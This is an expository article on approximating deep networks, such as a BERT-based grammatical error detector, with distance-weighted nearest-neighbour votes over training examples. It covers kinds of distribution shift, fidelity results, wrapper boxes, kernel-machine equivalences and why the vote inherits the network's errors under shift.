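# Nearest-neighbour approximations of deep networks under distribution shift

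## Distribution shift, nearest neighbours and what it means to hold the model and data fixed

A deep neural network computes its predictions from millions of weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why it made a particular prediction. A nearest-neighbour approximation replaces the network's output with a weighted vote over stored examples, usually taken from the training data, so every prediction comes with a list of the examples behind it. Networks often fail on data that differ from their training data, and a prediction based on visible examples may also be easier to correct or distrust when that happens.

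Grammar checking offers a simple case. Schmaltz (2021), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, trained a network to find grammatical errors in sentences by learners of English. The sentences come from the earlier release of Cambridge University Press and Assessment's *CLC FCE Dataset, version 1.1*, which contains 1,244 exam scripts that candidates for the First Certificate in English wrote in 2000 and 2001. A companion version, *FCE-public for error detection*, labels each token (roughly, each word or punctuation mark) as correct or incorrect; where a candidate left a word out, the error label goes to the next token. Schmaltz also added 2,000 sentences to the test from the One Billion Word Benchmark, which, according to Ngo (2021), in *No News is Good News*, consists of single sentences extracted from news articles. Schmaltz labelled all the news sentences correct, but the detector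 flagged a large number of errors in them, enough to cut one version's score by nearly half. Any real misprint it flagged would count as a false alarm, but misprints are presumably too rare in edited news to explain much of this.

### Kinds of shift

The training data consist of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ drawn from a source distribution $p(x, y)$. When people use the model, inputs and labels follow a target distribution $q(x, y)$. Distribution shift is any difference between $p$ and $q$. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) lets the label vary at random for a given $x$, which allows for noisy labels.

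Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the source distribution:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

The standard kinds of shift each keep one factor constant and let its partner change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (covariates) changes, $q(x) \neq p(x)$, while the distribution of labels given an input stays the same, $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

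In label shift the proportions of the labels change, $q(y) \neq p(y)$, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients are sick and then used during an outbreak. More patients are sick, but their X-rays look like those of earlier sick patients. The paper also shows that mistaking label shift for covariate shift can lead to errors. Suppose the only input is whether the patient coughs. During an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough rises, so a doctor who assumed covariate shift would keep using the old probability and miss cases. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls label shift "prior probability shift".

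In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same, so $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$ but $q(x) = p(x)$. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States.

The grammar case is mostly covariate shift, since a wrong preposition is wrong whoever writes it, but it does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The label proportions also change, with about 15% of the tokens in the learner test set carrying an error label and none of the news tokens. It is not strictly label shift either, because correct words in a news report do not look like correct words in an exam essay.

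Researchers therefore often describe a shift by where the data come from. Domain shift means that the task stays the same and the inputs come from another source, here news text instead of learners' essays. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, *distribution shift*, treat changes over time, environment or group as mostly a separate axis from the kinds above. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, make the idea precise. Each domain $d$ (a hospital, a wildlife camera, a country) has its own distribution $P_d$, and both training and test data are mixtures of domains:

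$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d \pi_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d \pi_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The training and test distributions differ only in the mixing weights $\pi_d$. If the test domains have weight zero in training, the model is tested on domains it has no examples of, as when a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from some hospitals is used in another. News sentences likewise had weight zero in training for Schmaltz's original detector. If every test domain occurs in training but in different proportions, the concern is performance on small groups. A classifier of toxic comments, for example, may do well on average but badly on comments that mention a minority.

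Out-of-distribution data are inputs far from anything in the training data, including inputs to which none of the known labels applies. For example, a grammar detector will label a line of computer code as correct or incorrect English, though it is neither. Koh and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any test data from a shifted distribution. The narrower sense is worth keeping because, when no label is right, no model can classify the input accurately, and the only good response is to give no answer.

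No method can handle every shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of photographs of cats and dogs. If the photographs stay the same but all the labels are swapped, nobody can detect the change from the new photographs alone. Lipton and colleagues add that the task is also impossible in general when source and target do not overlap. The textbook correction for covariate shift has the same limitation. It weights each training example by $q(x)/p(x)$, so that examples typical of the target count for more, but this ratio has no finite value where $p(x) = 0$. Any claim that a method is robust is therefore a claim about some family of shifts, even if the family is not stated.

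### The nearest-neighbour rule

The plain k-nearest-neighbour rule is one of the simplest predictors there is. Following Carnegie Mellon University's *k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022), a set of lecture notes, suppose that each of $n$ stored examples has a vector of features and a label $y$ of 0 or 1. For a new input $x_0$, find the $k$ stored vectors closest to it and average their labels:

$$\hat{p}(x_0) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_{(j)}$$

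where $y_{(j)}$ is the label of the $j$-th nearest example. Predict 1 if the average is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With $k = 5$ and three neighbours that carry an error label, the estimate is 0.6 and the answer is "error".

The only real choice is $k$. Increasing it averages out more label noise but brings in neighbours farther from the new input. It has to be chosen on separate data, because each stored example is its own nearest neighbour, so $k = 1$ will look perfect on the stored examples (unless identical inputs carry different labels).

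As $n$ grows, the error rate of the single nearest neighbour rule approaches a value at most twice that of the best possible classifier, under mild conditions. This result requires the nearest stored example to converge to $x_0$, which happens only if the source distribution puts some probability near $x_0$. According to the lecture notes, nearest neighbours are a poor idea in a region of zero probability. The rule as it stands also gives no sign of trouble there, because there are always $k$ nearest examples, however far away they are.

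Distance on raw inputs also becomes less useful as the number of features grows. With $d$ features and $n$ examples, the typical distance to the nearest example shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$. Halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples, which is four times as many with two features, about a thousand times with ten, and around $10^{30}$ times with a hundred. A small photograph has thousands of pixel values. The problem is even clearer for text, since two sentences can differ in only one preposition, and that preposition may be the error.

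The vote measures distance in the network's own representation, the list of numbers it computes from an input before making a prediction. Schmaltz uses a vector of 1,000 numbers for each token, taken just before the final decision and called the token's exemplar vector. The network computes this vector from the whole sentence, so it reflects context. One learner wrote "giving an answer at this question", and the stored token nearest to that "at" was the "at" in another learner's "I'm going to reply at your question", which is the same mistake. Comparing spellings would have matched every "at" in the corpus equally well, including the correct ones.

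This is an argument in principle more than a measured advantage, and it depends on how the exemplar vectors are distributed. If they filled a thousand-dimensional space evenly, the $n^{-1/d}$ problem would be as bad as ever. The argument assumes that training has arranged them along the few directions that matter for the label, but training can only do that for the kind of input in the training data. A second reason for using the representation does not depend on this assumption. When the aim is to reproduce a particular network's predictions, two inputs should count as similar if that network maps them to similar vectors.

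### What robustness can mean

People call a model robust for different reasons, most often because it keeps more of its accuracy on shifted data. But a gain on one shift may not carry over to another. Koh and colleagues point to earlier work in which models withstood artificial image corruptions but not a change of dataset. A model may also do better on shifted data only because it is better everywhere, so some researchers look at effective robustness, which is the accuracy beyond what a model's score on unshifted data would predict.

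A system can instead recognise that an input is unlike its training data and decline to predict, which is called selective prediction. The share of inputs that still get an answer is the coverage. Schmaltz proposes such a rule using the stored examples. If the nearest match is distant, or its label or prediction differs from the network's prediction for the input, the system rejects that prediction and passes the case to a person. The rule leaves the remaining predictions unchanged. Suppose a network is right on 70 of 100 inputs, and the rule declines 40 of them, 25 of which the network had wrong. The system then answers 60 inputs and gets 55 right, or 92%. This can be very valuable where errors are serious and a person is available, but the network doesn't get any more of the 100 inputs right, so accuracy means little here without the coverage.

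Resistance to adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters on purpose to force a wrong answer, is a different property again.

### What an intervention leaves unchanged

A new system may beat an old one on shifted data only because it uses a larger network or more training data. Testing whether the method itself helped requires holding the other ingredients constant. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) sorts adaptation methods by the data each one needs. The table below is similar but covers more ingredients. One of these is the support set, which consists of the stored examples used in the nearest-neighbour vote, with their labels and the network's outputs. It may be the same as the training set, overlap with it or be entirely separate.

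| Intervention | Trained weights | Architecture | Labelled training data | Support set | Unlabelled target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different training method | new | same | same | none | not used |
| Vote over training examples | same | same | same | training examples | not used |
| Declining when the nearest match is far | same | same | same | training examples | not used |
| Vote with new labelled examples added | same | same | same | enlarged | not used |
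| Test-time adaptation | partly new | same | same | none | used after training |
| Domain adaptation | new | same | same | none | used in training |

Holding the model and data fixed can mean two things. It can mean keeping the architecture and labelled training data the same but changing the training method. The baseline is then empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that minimises the average loss on the training data, and the new method produces different weights. It can also mean keeping the trained weights the same but changing how they are used, such as by taking a vote over the training examples or adding a threshold for declining to predict. A better training method may learn a representation that ERM would have missed, whereas a new way of using the same weights is limited to what the network already computes.

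Some interventions make it unclear whether the model and data are held fixed. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Wang and colleagues' version changes less than 1% of the parameters, so it nearly holds the weights fixed, but it uses target data that an ordinary network never uses. Adding labelled news sentences to the support set changes no weights but adds labelled data, so the fair comparison is with a network trained on those same sentences. Training methods can also differ, less obviously, in the information they use. Some that Koh and colleagues consider use a record of which hospital or camera each example came from, which plain ERM ignores even when it is available.

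Pretraining also belongs on the list. Schmaltz's detector is a small addition to BERT, a language model pretrained on 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text, so replacing BERT with a newer model would change both the architecture and the pretraining data.

If we fix either a network's architecture and training data or its trained weights, can any method improve its accuracy on shifted data, or can it only help identify which predictions to withhold?

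## How a network's prediction becomes a weighted vote over training examples

A vote approximation is a weighted vote over stored examples. It has a few adjustable numbers, which are tuned to reproduce a trained network's predictions as often as possible. The approximation's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network. Schmaltz built several approximations of the grammar detector.

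### Exemplar vectors and the support set

BERT's 340 million weights stay fixed. Its top layers and a table of word vectors convert each token into 4,396 numbers. A layer of 1,000 filters then computes the token's exemplar vector $r$ from these numbers, one entry per filter.

The network computes a token's score, $s$, from the same filters. Each filter contributes only to the score of the token with the highest value in the sentence, and negative values count as zero. The final layer multiplies each of these highest values by a trained weight. A token's score is the sum of these products over the filters for which it has the highest value, plus a constant. The detector flags the token as an error if its score is above zero.

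Schmaltz trained three versions of this detector. The first used token labels, and the second used only sentence labels, which record whether a sentence contains an error but not where. The third used sentence labels and an extra "min-max" loss, which pushes the lowest-scoring token in each sentence towards "correct" and the highest-scoring token towards the sentence's own label.

To build the support set, Schmaltz ran the trained network over the training sentences and stored each token's exemplar vector $r_k$, score $s_k$ and label $y_k$, which is $+1$ for an error and $-1$ for a correct token. Where only sentence labels exist, $y_k$ is the label of the whole sentence, so a correct word in a faulty sentence is stored with $+1$.

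The same network maps a new token to a vector $r$. The new token's Euclidean distance to each stored token is $d_k = \lVert r - r_k \rVert_2$, and the $K$ nearest stored tokens take part in the vote.

### The vote formula

In the plain nearest-neighbour rule every neighbour has the same say. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) compares this with kernel classification, a kind of election in which each training example votes for its own label and the weight of the vote depends on distance. Schmaltz combines the two, so that only the $K$ nearest examples vote and the closer ones count for more:

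$$f_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \beta + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \left(\tanh(s_k) + \gamma\, y_k\right), \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(-d_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(-d_j/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ is the new token in its sentence and $w_k$ is the weight of the $k$-th nearest stored token. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The function $\tanh$ keeps each stored score between $-1$ and $1$, which limits the effect of any extreme score. $\gamma$ sets how much a stored label counts relative to a stored score, and $\beta$ shifts every result by the same amount. The temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly weight falls with distance. The prediction is "error" if $f_{\text{KNN}}(x)$ is above zero and "correct" otherwise.

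Suppose that $K = 3$, $\tau = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and that the three nearest tokens have the distances, scores and labels below.

| Neighbour | Distance $d_k$ | $\exp(-d_k)$ | Weight $w_k$ | Score $s_k$ | $\tanh(s_k)$ | Label $y_k$ | $\tanh(s_k) + 0.5\,y_k$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1 | 0.368 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.96 | +1 | 1.46 | 0.97 |
| Next | 2 | 0.135 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.46 | +1 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
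| Farthest | 3 | 0.050 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.76 | −1 | −1.26 | −0.11 |

The contributions add up to about 1.10, mostly from the nearest token, so the prediction is "error". With $\tau = 10$ the weights would be almost equal, at 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

The stored scores matter a lot in this vote. If the nearest token's label were $-1$ instead of $+1$, the vote would fall to 0.43 and the prediction would still be "error". Even with all three labels at $-1$, the vote would be about 0.19. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a label outweighs the score stored beside it only if that score is between about $-0.55$ and $0.55$. The vote therefore reflects both the true labels and the network's predictions for similar tokens.

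Only differences between the distances affect the weights. Distances of 101, 102 and 103 give the same vote as 1, 2 and 3, because the common factor cancels. Schmaltz therefore treats the raw distance to the nearest match as separate evidence about reliability.

### Fitting the vote to the network

The formula has just three numbers to fit: $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$. Schmaltz chose them by gradient descent on this loss:

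$$L = -\sigma(s)\log \sigma(f_{\text{KNN}}(x)) - (1 - \sigma(s))\log\left(1 - \sigma(f_{\text{KNN}}(x))\right)$$

where $s$ is the network's score for the token $x$ and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ turns a score into a probability. In ordinary training the true label would stand where $\sigma(s)$ stands. Here the target is the network's own output, so if the network confidently flags a correct word, the loss is lowest when the vote flags it too. True labels enter only through the $y_k$ of the stored examples.

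Schmaltz fitted the three numbers on exam sentences that the network had not trained on, because each training token would be its own nearest neighbour. Half of the development set (sentences held out for tuning) was used for fitting, and the other half for picking the training pass with the fewest disagreements between vote and network. Whenever a pass failed to beat the best so far, the next passes used only the tokens on which the two disagreed. The one exception to the rule about labels is the detector trained on token labels, for which Schmaltz afterwards used token labels to tune the vote's decision threshold, as with the detector itself.

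Two variants don't calculate the weights from distances. The learned-weight version fits one weight for each neighbour rank, from nearest to farthest, with an extra loss that encourages the weights to decrease. This adds $K$ parameters and makes training sensitive to the starting values. The equal-weight version sets every $w_k$ to $1/K$ and fits only $\beta$ and $\gamma$, but anyone interpreting a prediction then has to consider the farthest neighbour as much as the nearest.

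Schmaltz and Rasooly (2022), in *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations*, extended the distance-weighted version to any number of classes $C$. Each class $c$ gets its own vote:

$$f^{c}_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \beta^c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\left(\tanh(s^c_k) + \gamma^c y^c_k\right)$$

where $s^c_k$ is the network's score for class $c$ on stored example $k$, and $y^c_k$ is $+1$ if the example belongs to that class and $-1$ if it doesn't. All the classes share the same weights $w_k$, which leaves $2C + 1$ numbers to fit: a $\beta^c$ and a $\gamma^c$ for each class and one temperature. For a task that assigns one of three labels to each amino acid in a protein, that makes seven. Schmaltz and Rasooly set $K = 25$ in all their experiments. They again fitted the vote to the network's outputs on a separate split of the data, and then used it in place of the network's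 own scores for everything that followed.

### Fidelity on source data

Schmaltz measured agreement on 14,867 tokens from 972 held-out exam sentences. The three columns on the right show the percentage of tokens for which each vote made the same prediction as the detector.

| Weights | Numbers fitted | Token labels | Sentence labels | Sentence labels, min-max loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example only | 2 | 96.5 | 92.8 | 95.8 |
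| Equal, $K = 8$ | 2 | 96.9 | 94.2 | 96.4 |
| Learned by rank, $K = 8$ | 11 | 97.0 | 94.2 | 96.4 |
| By distance, $K = 8$ | 3 | 97.0 | 94.3 | 96.5 |

The choice of weights hardly matters here, and a single neighbour does nearly as well as eight. Schmaltz also tried $K = 25$, which was only slightly better for some of the networks, but kept $K = 8$ because eight examples are easier for a person to read.

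These percentages make the agreement look closer than it is, because most tokens are correct and the detectors flag few of them. The precision and recall that Schmaltz reports on the test set imply that the detector trained on token labels flags only about 6% of tokens. A rule that never flagged anything would therefore agree with it about 94% of the time, against 97.0% for the vote. For the detector trained on plain sentence labels, the same rule would agree about 88% of the time, against 94.3% for the vote. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different held-out sentences, but it suggests that the vote still disagrees with each detector about half as often as the rule does. Schmaltz also reports an $F_{0.5}$ score, which combines precision and recall on flagged tokens and gives more weight to precision. When the detector's own predictions are treated as the truth, the distance-weighted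 votes score about 76 out of 100.

The detector's design explains part of the gap. A token's score depends on which filters respond more strongly to it than to any other token in the sentence. Two tokens with identical exemplar vectors can therefore have different scores if another token in one of their sentences produces a stronger response, so no function of the exemplar vector alone could reproduce every prediction.

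Schmaltz found that the vote and the detector are more likely to disagree when at least one of them is wrong, and that both fidelity and accuracy rise as the vote moves away from zero. The vote therefore matches the detector least often on the detector's mistakes, which are the predictions that people most want explained.

This may also be why the distance-weighted vote loses so little accuracy on source data, even though it doesn't match the network perfectly. Measured against the true labels of the same held-out tokens, the vote has an $F_{0.5}$ of 59.4, compared with 59.5 for the detector trained on token labels. For the two detectors trained on sentence labels, the vote is slightly better than the detector, at 48.1 against 44.9 and 52.9 against 49.6.

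### Simple classifiers on a network's features

Fitting the vote is simpler if it doesn't have to match the network. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a language model as usual, extract the vector it computes just before its final layer, and fit a classic classifier, the wrapper, to those vectors and the true labels. They tried k-nearest neighbours, a decision tree and a clustering method called L-means, which assigns an input the majority label of the nearest cluster. They say they aren't trying to approximate the network. The explanation "these examples decided the prediction" is true of the wrapper, but the network may well have predicted something else.

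A wrapper box is therefore a new classifier that uses an existing model's weights. Su and colleagues tested it with three language models on two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The nearest-neighbour wrapper's accuracy stayed within 1% of the original model's in all six cases. L-means, which reduced each training set to two or three clusters, lost less than 3%. They also report that wrappers on four larger language models, used without fine-tuning, did much better than the models themselves. But the wrappers learned from labelled training sets, so the improvement probably comes more from the labels than from nearest neighbours.

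Why should such simple rules do so well? Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, offer a partial answer for tasks with two classes. Let $g$ be a function that estimates the probability of a label from the features, such as a network's final layer. They prove that the nearest-neighbour error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most the order of

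$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} + L_g\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d} + \sqrt[4]{E_g}$$

where $n$ is the number of stored examples, $d$ is the number of features, $L_g$ limits how sharply $g$ can change between nearby points, and $E_g$ is the mean squared difference between $g$'s estimate and the true probability. Good features are those from which a smooth function can recover the label. For a standard final layer with weights $w$, $L_g$ is at most $\lVert w \rVert / 4$, so between two sets of features that support equally accurate final layers, the one with smaller final-layer weights should suit nearest neighbours better. Experiments with 30 sets of features on six datasets supported the role of both properties.

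The bound is weak for vectors with as many dimensions as Schmaltz's, though, because its middle term has the same $n^{-1/d}$ problem as distance on raw inputs. The evidence that nearest neighbours match a language model's final layer is still mostly experimental.

Su and colleagues also used wrapper boxes to test how much individual examples matter. For each prediction, they looked for a set of training examples whose removal would change it. With the nearest-neighbour wrapper they always found one, with a median size of 211 examples for toxic statements and about 78 for the sentence pairs. But they removed the examples only from the vote. The language model had already trained on those examples, which had therefore helped shape the vectors that determine which examples count as neighbours. Schmaltz's vote has the same limitation, because it identifies the examples behind a prediction only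 once the representation is given.

### Models built around neighbours from the start

Another option is to train the representation and the vote together. Ye, Leake and colleagues, in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, a paper accepted for the IJCAI 2025 conference, describe a network called NN-kNN whose final prediction is itself a sum over stored cases. It learns which features matter for each case, how much each case counts, and how far its influence reaches. A case $c$ at weighted distance $D_c$ from the input has the activation

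$$a_c = \sigma\left(\frac{8}{B}(b_c - D_c) - 4\right)$$

where $b_c$ is the learned range of the case and $B$ is its starting value. At the start of training, an identical input activates a case at 0.98 and an input at distance $B$ activates it at only 0.02. These activations don't have to sum to 1. An input far from every case activates almost nothing, whereas Schmaltz's weights always sum to 1 however far away the neighbours are.

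NN-kNN learns from the true labels, so it is a new model, not an approximation of an existing network. On seven small datasets of 110 to 1,797 examples, its results against an ordinary neural network were mixed but mostly good. Its accuracy was 93% against the network's 67% on an artificial striped pattern where the relevant feature changes from one region to another, and 95% against 99% on the Balance dataset. Ye and colleagues trained every model until its accuracy on the test data stopped improving, so all these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

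The conversion can also run the other way, from neighbours to network. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) rewrites an existing nearest-neighbour classifier exactly as a neural network. For each pair of stored points $u_i$ and $u_j$, one neuron computes

$$z_{ij} = 2(u_i - u_j)^{\mathsf T}\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}(u_i + u_j)\right) = \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2 - \lVert x - u_i \rVert^2$$

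which is positive when $x$ is closer to $u_i$. Later layers rank these comparisons to find the class whose $q$-th nearest example is closest, and the decisions are the same as the original classifier's. This shows that some networks are nearest-neighbour classifiers. It doesn't follow that a network trained in the usual way is one.

### Trained networks as sums over all their training examples

A separate line of theory does start from ordinary trained networks, and it takes into account how each example shaped the weights. The target form is a kernel machine:

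$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i} a_i K(x, x_i)$$

where $K$ measures the similarity of two inputs, $a_i$ is a fixed coefficient for training example $i$, and $b$ is a constant. This resembles the vote, but the sum runs over the whole training set instead of a few neighbours.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, reached something close to this form with the chain rule. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a sum of gradients, one per training example. A small change in the weights then changes the prediction for a new input $x$ by the dot product of that change with the gradient of the prediction. So the effect of every step on $f(x)$ splits into one part per training example, and adding up the steps gives

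$$f(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_i \int \ell'_i(t)\; \nabla_w f_t(x) \cdot \nabla_w f_t(x_i)\, dt$$

Here $f_0$ is the untrained network, $f_t$ is the network at time $t$ during training, $\nabla_w$ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and $\ell'_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for example $i$. A training example contributes strongly if the weight changes that moved its output also moved the output for $x$, and if its loss was still sensitive to its own output at the time.

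Domingos calls the integral of the dot product the path kernel. To factor it out of the formula, he has to average $\ell'_i$ over the path with weights that depend on $x$. The coefficients $a_i$ therefore change with every new input, as does $b$, the untrained network's output for $x$, whereas both are fixed in a true kernel machine. The result is exact only as the step size of gradient descent approaches zero, but Domingos considers it a good approximation in practice because step sizes are small.

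Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) disagree in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. They measured the error and found that training with ordinary step sizes departs considerably from the limit of infinitely small steps. Their version is exact for steps of any size. For each step, it uses each training example's gradient at the old weights, as gradient descent does, and averages the new input's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones.

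This approach has more conditions. Computing the sum requires saved weights from after every training step. The untrained network must also give the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues arranged by setting the final layer's weights to zero. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs also stays constant throughout training, the sum reduces to a single kernel machine. Otherwise, the result is a separate kernel machine for each training step. The gradient is constant for a classifier that outputs log probabilities and trains on the standard cross-entropy loss.

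Bell and colleagues checked the result on 3,000 artificial data points in three classes, where it reproduced a small network's outputs to machine precision. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, they had to evaluate the new input's gradient at 200 points within each training step. With one point per step, which corresponds to the earlier approximation, the match was visibly poor.

They also found that training examples' contributions to a prediction did not follow ordinary distance from the input. In most directions, the kernel grew larger and the estimated uncertainty smaller as the input moved away from the training data. An exact sum over training examples can therefore be quite unlike a vote among near neighbours. A prediction that draws on every training example is also hard for a person to check, although Domingos argues that his result makes networks much easier to interpret.

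Modern training rarely uses plain gradient descent. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) extended the exact sum to AdamW, a widely used optimiser, including training on small batches of data. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which adds a term to the sum that belongs to no training example. With 100 evaluation points per training step, the sum reproduced every decision of three small networks. With 10 points, it still matched more than 99% of decisions for two image classifiers, but only 75% for a network trained on modular addition.

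The exact calculation needs a lot of memory if every contribution is stored, because the number of contributions grows with the product of the number of training steps, weights, training examples and outputs. A network with a million weights, trained for 10,000 steps on 50,000 examples with 10 outputs, would need $5 \times 10^{15}$ numbers. Eichin and colleagues avoid this by adding up contributions they don't need separately, and also consider skipping some of the training steps.

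All of these methods need the network to weight the training examples for a new input, but some use it much more than others. Schmaltz's vote and the wrapper boxes run the trained network once, up to the representation, and then search the stored vectors. For each new input, the exact sums need the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights at many points along the training path. They can't be computed for the many networks published without their intermediate weights, whereas a vote approximation needs only the finished network and a set of labelled examples.

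## Why the vote inherits the network's errors under shift

If a vote approximation matched its network on every input, the two would make the same mistakes and have the same accuracy under any distribution shift. No real vote matches perfectly, so their accuracy can differ. The size of the difference depends on how often the vote and the network disagree on the shifted data, and on which of them is right when they do.

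### The disagreement bound

Let $D$ be the share of target inputs on which the vote and the network give different predictions. On all other inputs they are right or wrong together, so only the disagreements affect the difference in accuracy:

$$A_{\text{vote}} - A_{\text{net}} = P(\text{vote right, network wrong}) - P(\text{vote wrong, network right})$$

Both probabilities refer to target inputs. They add up to at most $D$, so the two accuracies can't differ by more than $D$.

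With two classes, exactly one of the two predictions is right in every disagreement. If the vote is right in a share $a$ of them, then

$$A_{\text{vote}} - A_{\text{net}} = aD - (1 - a)D = D(2a - 1)$$

Suppose $D = 0.10$ and $a = 0.55$. Out of 1,000 inputs, the vote and the network disagree on 100. The vote is right on 55 of these and the network on 45, so the vote gains 10 inputs, or one percentage point. At $a = 0.55$, even a vote that disagreed with the network on every input would gain only ten points. The vote can therefore gain a lot only if it disagrees with the network often and is right in most of those cases, but its three numbers are fitted to make disagreements rare.

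With three or more classes, the two predictions can disagree and both be wrong. The difference is then $D(a - b)$, where $b$ is the share of disagreements in which the network is right, and $a + b$ can be less than 1.

The bound applies to accuracy, not to the $F_{0.5}$ score, which can change much more when one class is rare. For example, if 150 of 1,000 tokens are real errors and a detector flags 60 tokens, 45 of them correctly, its accuracy is 88.0% and its $F_{0.5}$ is about 58. A vote that agreed with the detector everywhere except on the 15 false alarms would have an accuracy of 89.5%, only 1.5 points higher, but an $F_{0.5}$ of about 68.

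Fidelity on source data measures how often the vote and the network agree on source inputs, so it doesn't determine $D$, the share of target inputs on which they disagree. On 3% of tokens in exam sentences, Schmaltz's distance-weighted vote disagreed with the detector trained on token labels. If no input were more than five times as likely in the target as in the source, $D$ could be at most 15%. But if the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, the vote and the network could disagree on all of them, and the 3% would not limit $D$.

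$D$ is easy to measure without labels, by running both predictors on a sample of target inputs and counting the disagreements. Finding $a$ does require labels, at least for the inputs on which the predictors disagree.

### Errors in a shared representation

The vote inherits the network's errors mainly because both start from the same representation. If the network maps a shifted input among stored examples of the wrong class, those examples become its nearest neighbours and vote for that class.

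To see how this happens, suppose a detector computes just two features for each token. The first, $x_1$, is $+1$ if the word breaks a grammatical rule and $-1$ if it doesn't. The second, $x_2$, is $+1$ if the word is rare and $-1$ if it is common. The true label always equals $x_1$. Suppose that in the training essays every misused word is rare and every correct word is common. Rarity is then a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with whether a word is correct.

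Since the two features always agree in training, the network can rely mostly on rarity. Let its representation be $r = (x_1, 3x_2)$ and its score $s = x_1 + 3x_2$. The stored errors are all at $(1, 3)$ with a score of 4, and the stored correct words are all at $(-1, -3)$ with a score of $-4$, so the network gets every training example right.

Now the detector receives a rare word that a journalist has used correctly. Its features are $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$, so its vector is $(-1, 3)$ and its score is 2, which is a false alarm. The vector is at distance 2 from the stored errors and distance 6 from the stored correct words. With one neighbour of each kind and the same settings as before ($\tau = 1$, $\beta = 0$, $\gamma = 0.5$), the stored error gets 98% of the weight and the vote is 1.45, the same mistake the network makes. The vote also appears very confident, since an exact copy of a stored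 error would get 1.49.

The result depends entirely on how the representation scales the two features:

| Representation | Distance to stored errors | Distance to stored correct words | Vote on the correct rare word |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1, 3x_2)$ | 2 | 6 | error (wrong) |
| $(x_1, x_2)$ | 2 | 2 | tie |
| $(3x_1, x_2)$ | 6 | 2 | correct (right) |

All three representations contain the same information, including the feature that determines the true label, so retraining only a network's last layer can sometimes correct this kind of error. A vote over the original training examples can't correct it, because those examples contain no rare words used correctly.

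Other representations discard the information altogether. Rimanic and colleagues give the example of a transformation that records only whether a point in the plane lies inside a circle. On the source distribution, one class is inside the circle and the other outside, so the transformation loses nothing useful. On the target distribution, the circle contains points from both classes, and no classifier that uses only the transformed data can separate them.

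They also prove that this loss is small if the two distributions are close enough. The lowest error achievable from the features, compared with the lowest achievable from the raw inputs, increases by at most $\varepsilon$ more on the target than on the source if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8 \ln 2}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This is a strict condition. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or ten percentage points, the divergence has to be below 0.002 bits, and it is infinite if the source contains inputs that never occur in the target. Features can still transfer well when the condition fails, though, and Rimanic and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained ones often do.

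There is some indirect evidence that classes become harder to tell apart inside real networks under shift. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) studied three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they recorded how often each weight's product with its incoming activation was unusually large, then measured how much these patterns differed between classes. The average difference fell from 0.37 on ImageNet to 0.06 on ImageNet-R, which contains stylised pictures of ImageNet classes, for InceptionV3, from 0.23 to 0.08 for ResNet-50, and from 0.12 to 0.03 for ViT-B/32.

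But a vote compares activations, not these patterns of weights. When Khaitan and Banerjee tried measures based on activations, the results were inconsistent, and some untrained networks appeared to separate the classes better than trained ones. Their study therefore supports the idea that shift blurs the classes, but it doesn't show that shifted inputs end up nearest to examples of the wrong class.

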